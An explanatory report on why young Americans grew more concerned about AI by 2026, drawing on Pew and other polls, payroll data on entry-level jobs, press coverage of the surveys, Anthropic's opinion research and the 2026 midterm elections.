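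This result is hard to reconcile with a sudden collapse in entry-level work, but it conflicts less with the Stanford findings. The exposure gap has grown gradually since 2022, so some of it was already present in the earlier summers used for comparison. Graduates who take jobs less exposed to AI don't count as unemployed. The survey's sample is also small for a single age group and education level, so a modest increase in unemployment could go undetected.

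### The newest figures and computing enrollment

Employment of young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI was still shrinking in summer 2026. Nela Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reports that employment in these jobs fell 4.3% over the year to June among workers aged 22 to 25 (Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*), while employment in the least exposed jobs was flat for that age group. The annual decline was 3% in July, the 34th month in a row with a decline (Richardson). One month's smaller decline is not enough to show that the trend is turning.

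The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's October update shows that among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile, employment has shrunk by 4.5% a year for women and 2.5% for men since November 2022. Young women are also more likely than young men to work in that quintile (44% against 32%). But over the past year, young women's employment fell by 3.6% in the least exposed quintile too, while young men's grew by 1.1%, so something besides AI must be holding back women's employment.

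Undergraduate enrollment in computing programs at US colleges has been falling. Students may already be responding to the job market, since software development is one of the occupations where ADP's records show large declines in employment for workers aged 22 to 25.

The decline alone doesn't show why students are choosing other subjects. Some may have reacted to technology-company layoffs that had little to do with AI, and others may believe that chatbots will write most software by the time they graduate. Both groups could be acting on expectations, whether or not AI has yet put any programmer out of work.

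The shift will also complicate future studies. Students who entered college in fall 2026 will mostly graduate around 2030. If there are fewer young programmers by then, part of the reason will be that fewer people studied programming, and researchers won't be able to tell from payroll records alone how much of the decline came from that and how much from employers' reluctance to hire.

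## What worries people about AI besides jobs?

Young adults stand out most clearly in expecting AI to make people less creative and worse at forming relationships. They are no more likely than older people to think AI is advancing too fast. Worries about privacy, fake images and human survival are also widespread, but it is less clear whether young adults feel them more strongly than others do.

### In their own words

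In November 2021, Pew asked people who were more concerned than excited about AI to give their main reason in their own words. Job loss was the most common category of answer, followed by surveillance, hacking and privacy (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 99*, 2022). One woman in her 70s wondered about people whose jobs disappear: "Then what will those people do to survive in life?" (Pew Research Center, 2022).

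In June 2025, Pew asked a similar question of people who rated AI's risks for society as high or very high. The table compares the 2021 answers with those in the Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025).

| Main reason | November 2021 | June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job loss | 19% | 9% |
| Privacy and security (in 2021, also surveillance and hacking) | 16% | 3% |
| Loss of human connection or human qualities | 12% | About 5% |
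| AI becoming too powerful or taking over | 8% | 9% |
| People misusing AI (in 2025, including scams and hacking) | 8% | 11% |
| People relying on AI too much, thinking less or getting lazy | 7% | 22% |
| AI making mistakes | 6% | 3% |
| Lack of regulation or control | 2% | 8% |
| Difficulty telling what is real | No such category | 11% |
| Misinformation | No such category | 6% |

Overreliance on AI went from one of the less common reasons for concern to the most common. One woman in her 30s wrote that overcoming obstacles "is essential to forming our character". The Pew Research Center groups overreliance with answers about creativity, education and social connection, and 27% of the people asked gave an answer in this group.

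Some of the change comes from whom Pew asked. In 2021 it asked the 37% of adults who were mainly concerned, and in 2025 the 57% who saw high risks. As a share of all adults, those citing job loss fell only from about 7% to 5%, while those citing overreliance rose from about 3% to 13%. Pew also counted hacking as a privacy problem in 2021 but as misuse in 2025, so privacy probably fell less than the table suggests. But even privacy and misuse combined fell from about 24% to 14%.

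The order of the questions may have mattered more. In 2021, Pew asked for a reason right after the concern question, which followed only a general question about technology or science. In 2025, about a dozen questions about AI came first, including whether people could tell AI-made content from human work, how much control they had over AI in their lives, and how concerned they were that AI would make people less able to do things on their own.

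Those subjects closely match the three largest groups of answers, which were the loss of human abilities and connections (27%), less accurate information (18%) and weak human control over AI (17%). None of the earlier questions that Pew published mentioned jobs or privacy. Some respondents may therefore have written about subjects the survey had just raised. Pew could measure this effect by asking a random half of the sample for their reasons at the start.

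Still, question order probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two surveys. ChatGPT came out between them, and it makes more sense to worry that people will stop thinking for themselves once a chatbot can write their essays. The comparison is good evidence that overreliance became a more familiar worry, but weak evidence that people worried less about jobs. When Pew asked about jobs directly, the share expecting losses rose between 2024 and 2026.

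### Why direct questions give a different ranking

In February 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure and only 3% expected it to become more secure, Gottfried and colleagues report. Yet few people had named privacy as their main reason for seeing high risks in 2025. Other worries also look much more common when a pollster asks about them directly:

| Worry | Named as a main reason for seeing high risks, June 2025 | Answer to a direct question, all adults |
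| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 71% expect their information to be less secure |
| Creativity | 1% | 53% expect people to get worse at thinking creatively |
| Relationships | 2% | 50% expect people to get worse at forming them |
| Telling what is real | 11% | 76% find it extremely or very important to recognize AI-made content |
| AI taking over | 9% | 73% are somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival |

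The survival figure comes from the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, and the others come from Pew.

Asking people for their main reason for concern can miss worries that many of them share. Suppose 100 people all worry most about jobs and second most about privacy. None would name privacy as their main reason, but all 100 would say they worry about it if asked directly. An open question shows which worries are foremost in people's minds, and direct questions show how widespread each one is.

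People also have to come up with their own answer to an open question, so they are more likely to mention something they recently read about or something an earlier question brought up. A direct question reminds everyone of the worry, including people who hadn't thought about it for months, and agreeing takes little effort.

Some direct questions measure what people expect from AI rather than what worries them, so a person who expects it to weaken data security may not care much. Kikuchi and colleagues, reporting on Wave 195, found that 34% of adults used chatbots for health information. Of those users, 29% were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% were somewhat comfortable, and 26% were not too comfortable or not comfortable at all. But people who care a lot about privacy may avoid chatbots altogether. More than half of the non-users in Pew's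 February survey said concern about their personal information was a major reason they didn't use them.

Many Americans want to be able to recognize AI-made content but doubt that they can. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 53% of adults were not too confident or not at all confident that they could tell it from human work. People also mind the use of AI more in some things than in others. Pew found that 71% would think less of a candidate if they learned that AI had written a speech they liked. Only 38% would like a song less after learning that AI had made it, and 58% wouldn't change their minds.

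Poll results on fear for human survival also need careful reading. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of wiping out humanity could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about that, yet name job loss as the main risk because it seems far more likely. The fear may also have grown, since Quinnipiac ran its poll 15 months after Pew asked its open question, and AI improved a great deal in that time. Quinnipiac's 73% covers adults of all ages, so it doesn't show whether young adults are more afraid than others.

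### Worries that young and old share

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 61% and 65% of every age group chose "too quickly". Young adults were clearly more likely than others to expect AI to harm society, so something other than speed must explain their extra pessimism. The AP-NORC poll in September did find an age difference on this subject, but its size is unknown.

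Lack of control over AI isn't a particularly young worry either. The share of adults who wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives rose from 55% in 2024 to 61% in June 2025. The Pew Research Center gives these figures by age for 2025:

| Age | Feel they have little or no control | Want more control | Comfortable with the control they have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 42% | 59% | 29% |
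| 30–49 | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 50–64 | 61% | 66% | 13% |
| 65 and over | 74% | 59% | 7% |

Young adults felt more in control than the other three groups did, perhaps because they use AI more and know better how to avoid or adjust it. Most still wanted more control.

Most Americans also distrust the institutions that might manage AI's risks. In February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In both years, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That share rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans, according to Gottfried and colleagues.

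Those figures aren't split by age. If young adults were 60% Democrats and 40% Republicans and answered like others in their party, about 60% of them would lack confidence in companies, almost the same as the national figure. But in Gallup's surveys, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has fallen faster among young adults than among all adults.

Wave 195 also covered two subjects that Pew left out of its August 18 article. In July, Pew reported that most Americans see China as ahead of the United States in AI development, and that 43% think US leadership is extremely or very important. Few people seem to conclude that AI should advance faster, since hardly anyone in February thought it was moving too slowly.

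On August 25, Kikuchi and colleagues also reported whether people think chatbots do more to help or hurt those who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress. Each pair below gives the percentage who said "hurt", then the percentage who said "help".

| Reason for using a chatbot | Young adults | All adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness | 49 / 23 | 39 / 19 |
| Depression | 41 / 23 | 36 / 17 |
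| Stress | About even | 29 / 22 |

Young adults were more likely than adults overall to say that chatbots hurt lonely people, but also more likely to say that chatbots help them, because fewer young adults were unsure. At least four in ten people aged 65 and over weren't sure. Among those who chose either "hurt" or "help" for loneliness, 68% of young adults and 67% of all adults said "hurt". For depression, the figures were 64% and 68%. Young adults were evenly divided about stress, while adults in general leaned toward "hurt". Young adults use chatbots for emotional support more than older people do, so some of them may be judging from experience.

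In the same survey, 21% of people who were more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health information, compared with 60% of those who were more excited than concerned.

### What sets young adults apart

Young adults differ most from older people in how they expect AI to affect human abilities and relationships. The Pew Research Center published the June 2025 figures for the youngest and oldest groups. The column for people aged 30 to 64 is an estimate based on those figures and the national ones.

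| Expectation or worry | 18–29 | 30–64 (estimate) | 65 and over | All adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will make people worse at thinking creatively | 61% | 55% | 42% | 53% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 58% | 51% | 40% | 50% |
| Extremely or very concerned that people will become less able to do things on their own | 57% | 51% | 46% | 51% |

The differences between young adults and the oldest group are well beyond the margin of error of about 5 points. The estimated differences between young adults and people aged 30 to 64 are 6 or 7 points, only slightly above their margin of error, also about 5 points.

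Few people of any age expected AI to make people more creative (16% of all adults) or better at forming relationships (5%). Adults were less negative about problem-solving, with 29% expecting AI to make people better at it and 38% expecting it to make them worse.

Here too, some of the gap between young and old exists because older people were more likely to say they weren't sure. If, for example, 10% of young adults and 30% of people aged 65 and over were unsure about creativity, the 19-point gap would shrink to about 8 points among those with a view.

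Another survey, published in October 2025 by the polling firm SSRS and the Project Liberty Institute, which studies technology's effects on society, found a similar pattern for relationships. According to Edison Research's *Majority of 18-29-Year-Olds Believe AI Hurts Our Ability to Connect with Others* (2025), 61% of young adults and 56% of all adults expected that more use of AI would harm people's ability to form meaningful relationships.

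The worry that AI will harm relationships is common even among people who use it constantly or every day. Project Liberty's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* reports that 53% of these users expected AI to make people worse at forming relationships, while 12% expected it to make them better. They were more hopeful about problem-solving, which 46% expected AI to improve. In most surveys, frequent users are much more positive about AI than other people, yet many of them share this fear. A person may like using a chatbot for work and still worry about friends confiding in one.

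These worries alone can't explain why young adults became the second most concerned age group in 2026. In June 2025, young adults were already the most pessimistic about AI's effects on creativity and relationships, but they were still the least concerned of the four age groups overall, with 47% concerned. At least 14% of them expected AI to make people less creative but weren't mainly concerned about AI overall. They may have thought its benefits made up for the harm.

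If young adults later lost hope in those benefits, more of them could have become mainly concerned even if their worries hadn't grown. Pew's August 2026 article covered only the concern question and jobs, so it can't show whether this happened or whether worries about creativity and relationships increased.

Before ChatGPT, too, young adults were sometimes more worried about AI than older people. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 42% of young adults thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be bad for society, compared with 16% of people aged 65 and over. But older people were more worried about AI making important life decisions for people, by 82% to 63%. Young adults' wariness of police surveillance may not extend to privacy in general. In 2026, 71% of respondents expected AI to make their information less secure, but that figure is not broken down by age.

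Teenagers seem more hopeful than young adults, at least about themselves. In a February 2026 report, the Pew Research Center found that teens tended to expect AI to affect their own lives more positively than negatively. Young adults tended to expect the opposite that month. About the same share of both groups use chatbots (64% of teens), so the rate of use doesn't explain the difference. Just over half of teens have used chatbots for help with schoolwork, and 12% have received emotional support from them.

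Teenagers may be more optimistic because most of them don't yet have to find a full-time job. Their answers make it less likely that new 18-year-olds are driving the rise in concern among young adults, since teenagers who stay hopeful as they reach adulthood should lower the concerned share. But Pew didn't ask teens whether they were more excited or more concerned, and a teenager can expect AI to be good for her own life while worrying about what it will do to everyone else.

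## How did the press and the technology industry respond?

Young Americans' distrust of AI was in the news before Pew published its survey in August 2026. In May, graduates at several universities booed commencement speakers who praised AI. Most of the August coverage reported Pew's main figures correctly and linked the growing concern to fears about jobs. But two outlets also said that established workers were growing more positive about AI, which Pew's data don't show.

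### Booing at graduation

McClain and Park's article links to an Associated Press report, *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026), which describes four graduation ceremonies. On May 8, the real estate executive Gloria Caulfield told graduates of the University of Central Florida that AI was "the next industrial revolution", and the booing started almost immediately, according to Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026). The next day, students at Middle Tennessee State University booed the music executive Scott Borchetta, who told them to "deal with it".

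The best-known speaker was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who addressed about 10,000 University of Arizona graduates on May 15. As people jeered, he said he understood their fear "that the machines are coming, that the jobs are evaporating". At Marquette University in Milwaukee, students had petitioned against a speaker from the software company Adobe who promotes AI, but the university kept him and some of the students booed.

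The students had several complaints. Olivia Malone, an Arizona graduate, said that students were discouraged from using AI and penalized for it, and then had to listen to a champion of it. Sami Wargo of Marquette had applied for about 30 jobs without getting one. Many of the ads were for people who could "collaborate with AI", but most of her classes had banned it. At Arizona, some people objected to Schmidt himself, whose name appears in files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, though this doesn't imply wrongdoing. Malone heard people around her shouting about the files.

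The Central Florida ceremony is better evidence that graduates were objecting to AI. They cheered when Caulfield said that AI had not been a factor in people's lives a few years earlier, and jeered again when she said it was now in the palm of their hands.

Booing doesn't show how common an opinion is. If 500 people in a crowd of 10,000 boo, everyone will hear them, even though the other 95% are quiet. Some of those people may agree with the booing, and others may be embarrassed by it. Reporters also had little reason to cover ceremonies where graduates politely applauded a speech about AI. A year's graduates are only a small part of the 18-to-29 age group, which includes many people who never went to college. The AP report also cites a 2025 Harvard poll in which about 70% of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, which is better evidence of how widespread the worry was.

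The protests show that some graduates felt strongly enough to interrupt their own ceremony, and Pew's concern question doesn't measure that strength of feeling. The protests can't have started the rise in concern, which was well under way by June 2025, but the publicity may have added to it in the weeks before Pew's latest survey.

### How the press reported the survey

Axios covered the results on the day Pew released them, and The Next Web followed a day later. Bloomberg's *Young Americans become more hostile to AI, fearing job losses* and TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported the same figures with different emphasis.

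| Outlet | Main news | Explanation | Caveat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axios | Most adults under 30 are more concerned than excited | Worries about jobs and society, plus alarming headlines | AI costs fewer jobs than people think, and remote work may be slowing junior hiring |
| Bloomberg | The youngest workers are increasingly skeptical | Fear of widespread job losses | AI's effect on hiring is hard to measure because the economy weakened at the same time |
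| The Next Web | Americans under 30 have changed their minds | Pressure on entry-level jobs | The cause is unsettled, and weak hiring may be doing more damage than AI |
| TechRadar | Most Americans are more concerned than excited | Fear that AI will replace workers | None |

All four connected the change to jobs. That is a reasonable guess, but Pew didn't ask respondents in June why they were concerned. Growing pessimism about jobs could directly account for only part of the rise among young adults. Bloomberg's reference to "widespread" losses also goes beyond the survey, since Pew asked whether there would be fewer jobs, not how many would be lost.

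The caveats in the first three articles are about whether AI is actually reducing employment. A reader could easily mistake them for doubts about whether job fears explain the change in opinion, but people can worry about job losses that never happen.

### Have established workers warmed to AI?

Bloomberg wrote that people well established in the workplace are "increasingly positive about AI", and took this as support for the theory that AI favors experience. The Next Web made the same claim and attributed it to Pew's data.

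Pew's August article groups people by age and doesn't report their career stage. A 45-year-old who has just retrained as a nurse is new to her job, while a 28-year-old electrician may have ten years' experience. Even if age is a fair substitute for career stage, the figures don't fit the claim. Among people aged 30 to 49, the share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 12% in the last year, and the concerned share rose from 48% to 51%.

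The claim probably comes from the 50-to-64 group, whose concern has fallen since 2023. But that group became more ambivalent, not more positive. Its members also became no more hopeful about jobs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they see AI as an advantage for people like themselves.

Even so, many experienced workers may be benefiting from AI. To show that this is improving their opinions of it, a pollster would have to ask people how long they had worked in their field and repeat the question over time.

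### Smaller errors

The clearest mistake is in *More than half of young consumers wary of AI* (2026), a short item in the trade publication Retail Customer Experience. It reports that more than half of young adults are mainly concerned, "an increase from 37% in 2021", but the 37% is the figure for all adults. Only 31% of young adults were mainly concerned in 2021, so the article makes a 24-point rise look like one of 18 points and hides the fact that young adults started out less concerned than the rest of the country. It also gives 9% as mainly excited and 37% as equally concerned and excited, without mentioning that these figures cover all adults.

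TechRadar reported that in 2024, 63% of young adults expected fewer jobs, but the correct figure is 61%. The 63% is Pew's 2026 figure for people aged 65 and over, so the writer may have misread the chart. The article also calls job replacement the "main concern" of most people in that age group. Pew found that 63% of them expected fewer jobs, but people who expect fewer jobs may worry more about something else, such as scams.

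Between 2024 and 2026, the share of young adults expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points, while the concerned share rose by 16. Yet after reporting the rise in concern, The Next Web said that "the job numbers moved faster", which is true only if one compares the two-year rise in job pessimism with the average pace at which concern has grown since 2021. The article also ends by describing young people as the ones who most expect AI to remove jobs, but they were level with people aged 30 to 64.

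Axios concluded that Americans are "warier about the technology than ever". "As wary as ever" would have been safer, because the share of Americans who were concerned was also 52% in 2023, and the share who are mainly excited has fallen by only one point since then.

None of the five articles gives the margin of error for young adults, which is large enough to make the new majority very uncertain. They also don't mention that the national figure has barely changed since 2023, though McClain and Park point out that most of the rise among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years.

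### Older remarks presented with the survey

No AI company, investor or official responds to the survey in any of these articles. TechRadar's headline suggests that some did, because it describes technology leaders as "desperately trying to calm the number one fear". But the remarks it cites are separate statements about AI and work, which the article doesn't present as responses to Pew.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been wrong about AI's social and economic effects, and played down talk of a "jobs apocalypse". Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that executives were using AI as an easy excuse for that year's layoffs. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, predicted that AI would create a labor shortage. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg expected new industries and jobs but did not say what they would be.

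Huang may be right about the layoffs, but that may not reassure new graduates. If companies respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, as some of the payroll evidence suggests, graduates can have a harder time finding work even if nobody is laid off. A labor shortage in some future industry doesn't help them much either, unless they can tell which industry to train for.

The industry had also given people some of their reasons to worry. At an event after the November elections, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said AI executives' public warnings about job losses had reinforced people's anxieties, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, complained there that executives had warned of job losses without explaining how AI would help ordinary people. But if executives expect large job losses,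 it would be dishonest to keep quiet about them to improve the public's mood.

### Anthropic's surveys

Of the companies covered here, Anthropic has published the most detailed research on public opinion. It began the research before Pew's August article and doesn't present it as a reply to that article.

In November and December 2025, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic (2026) published the results in June. Given a list of 20 possible harms, 64% said they were worried about job loss, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. So TechRadar may well be right that job loss is the most common fear, though Pew's survey didn't establish this.

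The sample gives a margin of error of 0.6 points, but YouGov's panel is opt-in, and a large sample doesn't correct for any differences between people who join and people who don't. Anthropic also has an interest in the subject, though it did publish results unfavorable to the industry. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution on the list. The share was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts.

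Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. This conflicts with earlier findings by Pew and Gallup that workers who used AI more were more likely to fear for their own prospects. Differences in the questions may explain the conflict, since a programmer can feel calm about AI's effect on employment in general while suspecting that her own job is unusually exposed. Anthropic thinks people who use AI may worry less because they learn skills or see its limits, but people who already liked AI may also have been the first to use it.

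Anthropic said that measuring the public's hopes and concerns would help it and other companies meet them. It pointed to its recent policy proposals, including mandatory independent testing of the most advanced models, government power to block or recall dangerous ones, and support for displaced workers. It has also launched a fellowship for people early in their careers who want to extend AI's benefits to American communities, though a fellowship can do little about the number of entry-level jobs in the country.

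#### The expectations gap

In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff, according to a Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report the results:

| Expectation or experience | US public | Anthropic staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
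| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

The staff figures cover only those who responded. Anthropic's staff see its newest models before the public does, so they are better informed, but they also chose to work at an AI company and probably expected a lot from the technology before they joined.

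In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. Explaining how capable AI will become may therefore not reassure the public. The pattern suggests that a bookkeeper who came to expect AI to do three quarters of her work, rather than a quarter, would also expect more unemployment. She might become more excited too, but could still be in Pew's concerned group. However, the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show how anyone would react to new information.

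The public's expectations were also high. When the researchers entered each person's answers into an economic model, the median answer from the public implied growth of 5.4% in 2030 and the median from staff implied 17.1%, compared with the 2% or 3% a year at which the US economy normally grows. Many Americans who worry about AI evidently also expect it to achieve a great deal.

#### Fewer beginners

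On the same day, Anthropic reported that junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Managers had begun to look more for judgment and independence and less for technical knowledge.

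A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior jobs. Suppose a company hires 100 people one year, 40 of them juniors, and 300 the next, 60 of them juniors. The junior share falls from 40% to 20%, but the number of juniors hired rises by half. If total hiring had stayed the same, that fall in the share would have cut junior hiring in half.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring. They were Anthropic's customers, and the interviews can't show how common this is in the economy. But their accounts are closer to what young people say they fear than Huang's remark about layoffs is.

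### Did AI matter to young voters?

Voters under 30 strongly backed Democrats in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. In an early exit poll, they preferred Democratic candidates for Congress by 73% to 25%, according to *The Gen Z Midterm Vote and What It Means* (Deckman, 2026). The AP Voter Poll, which surveyed more than 100,000 voters, also found that about three quarters of them voted Democratic in House races.

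There is little sign that AI was the reason. Deckman, who heads the polling organization PRRI, links young men's swing to disappointment with President Trump over issues including the economy and the war with Iran. Swenson, Rankin and Thomson-DeVeaux (2026) give similar reasons for young voters in general in *Young voters overwhelmingly backed Democrats this year*, and mention AI only in passing. A few young people told them that data center projects near their homes had influenced their vote.

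*Blue Wave 2026* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, reports that Gen Z voters' top five issues were the cost of living, jobs, healthcare, housing and the immigration agency ICE. Some voters who chose jobs may have had AI in mind, but the list doesn't show how many.

Navigator also asked voters to choose between a progressive and a conservative position on more than a dozen issues. On AI, Gen Z was slightly less progressive than older generations. The progressive position probably called for stricter rules. If so, young voters supported such rules slightly less than older voters did, even though Pew had found young adults as concerned as most other adults. Young people who vote in midterms may also think differently about AI from those who don't vote.

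Democrats and Republicans had been almost equally concerned about AI in June 2025, so concern was a poor indicator of a person's party. The issue could still have helped Democrats if worried voters trusted them more on it.

#### One percent or over half?

Polls of voters of all ages seem to contradict each other. Mills reports that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. But in exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters called data centers a major factor.

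The CBS figure and Buchanan's 1% can both be true. A voter may choose a candidate mainly because of grocery prices and also care a good deal about the data center planned near her house. She would count toward the CBS figure but not toward Buchanan's. Buchanan's respondents also named AI companies and data centers among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, so a low ranking didn't mean they had no opinion.

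Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

Besides AI, people worried about electricity bills, water and the environment, so a vote against a data center isn't necessarily a vote against AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may still not want a huge windowless building nearby. Persily thought wider anxieties about AI influenced how people saw the buildings, but he warned against dismissing the practical objections. The local results also don't show how young people voted.

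#### What politicians and donors did

Politicians seem to have paid more attention to data centers than to young people's worries about AI. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Mamo said that Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who lost, and Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat who won, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public pressure but had not seen their private polling.

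Campaigners then used polls to support their case. Climate Power, an environmental group, publicized an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). The group wants politicians to act on the issue, which is a reason to check its figure against other evidence.

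Part of the industry spent heavily to influence the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding in August 2025 and supported candidates from both parties. Chow (2026) judged in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that well-funded groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. The network was not a response to Pew's August article, since it began a year earlier.

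During the campaign, young union members in Michigan told Mamo they were afraid of spending years learning a trade and going into debt, only for AI to take the jobs. When a moderator asked what politicians could do for such people, Mamo said he didn't think there was yet "a robust policy response". He suggested training and perhaps rules on layoffs caused by AI, but admitted it would be hard to prove that AI had caused a layoff. Such rules also wouldn't help people who were never hired.
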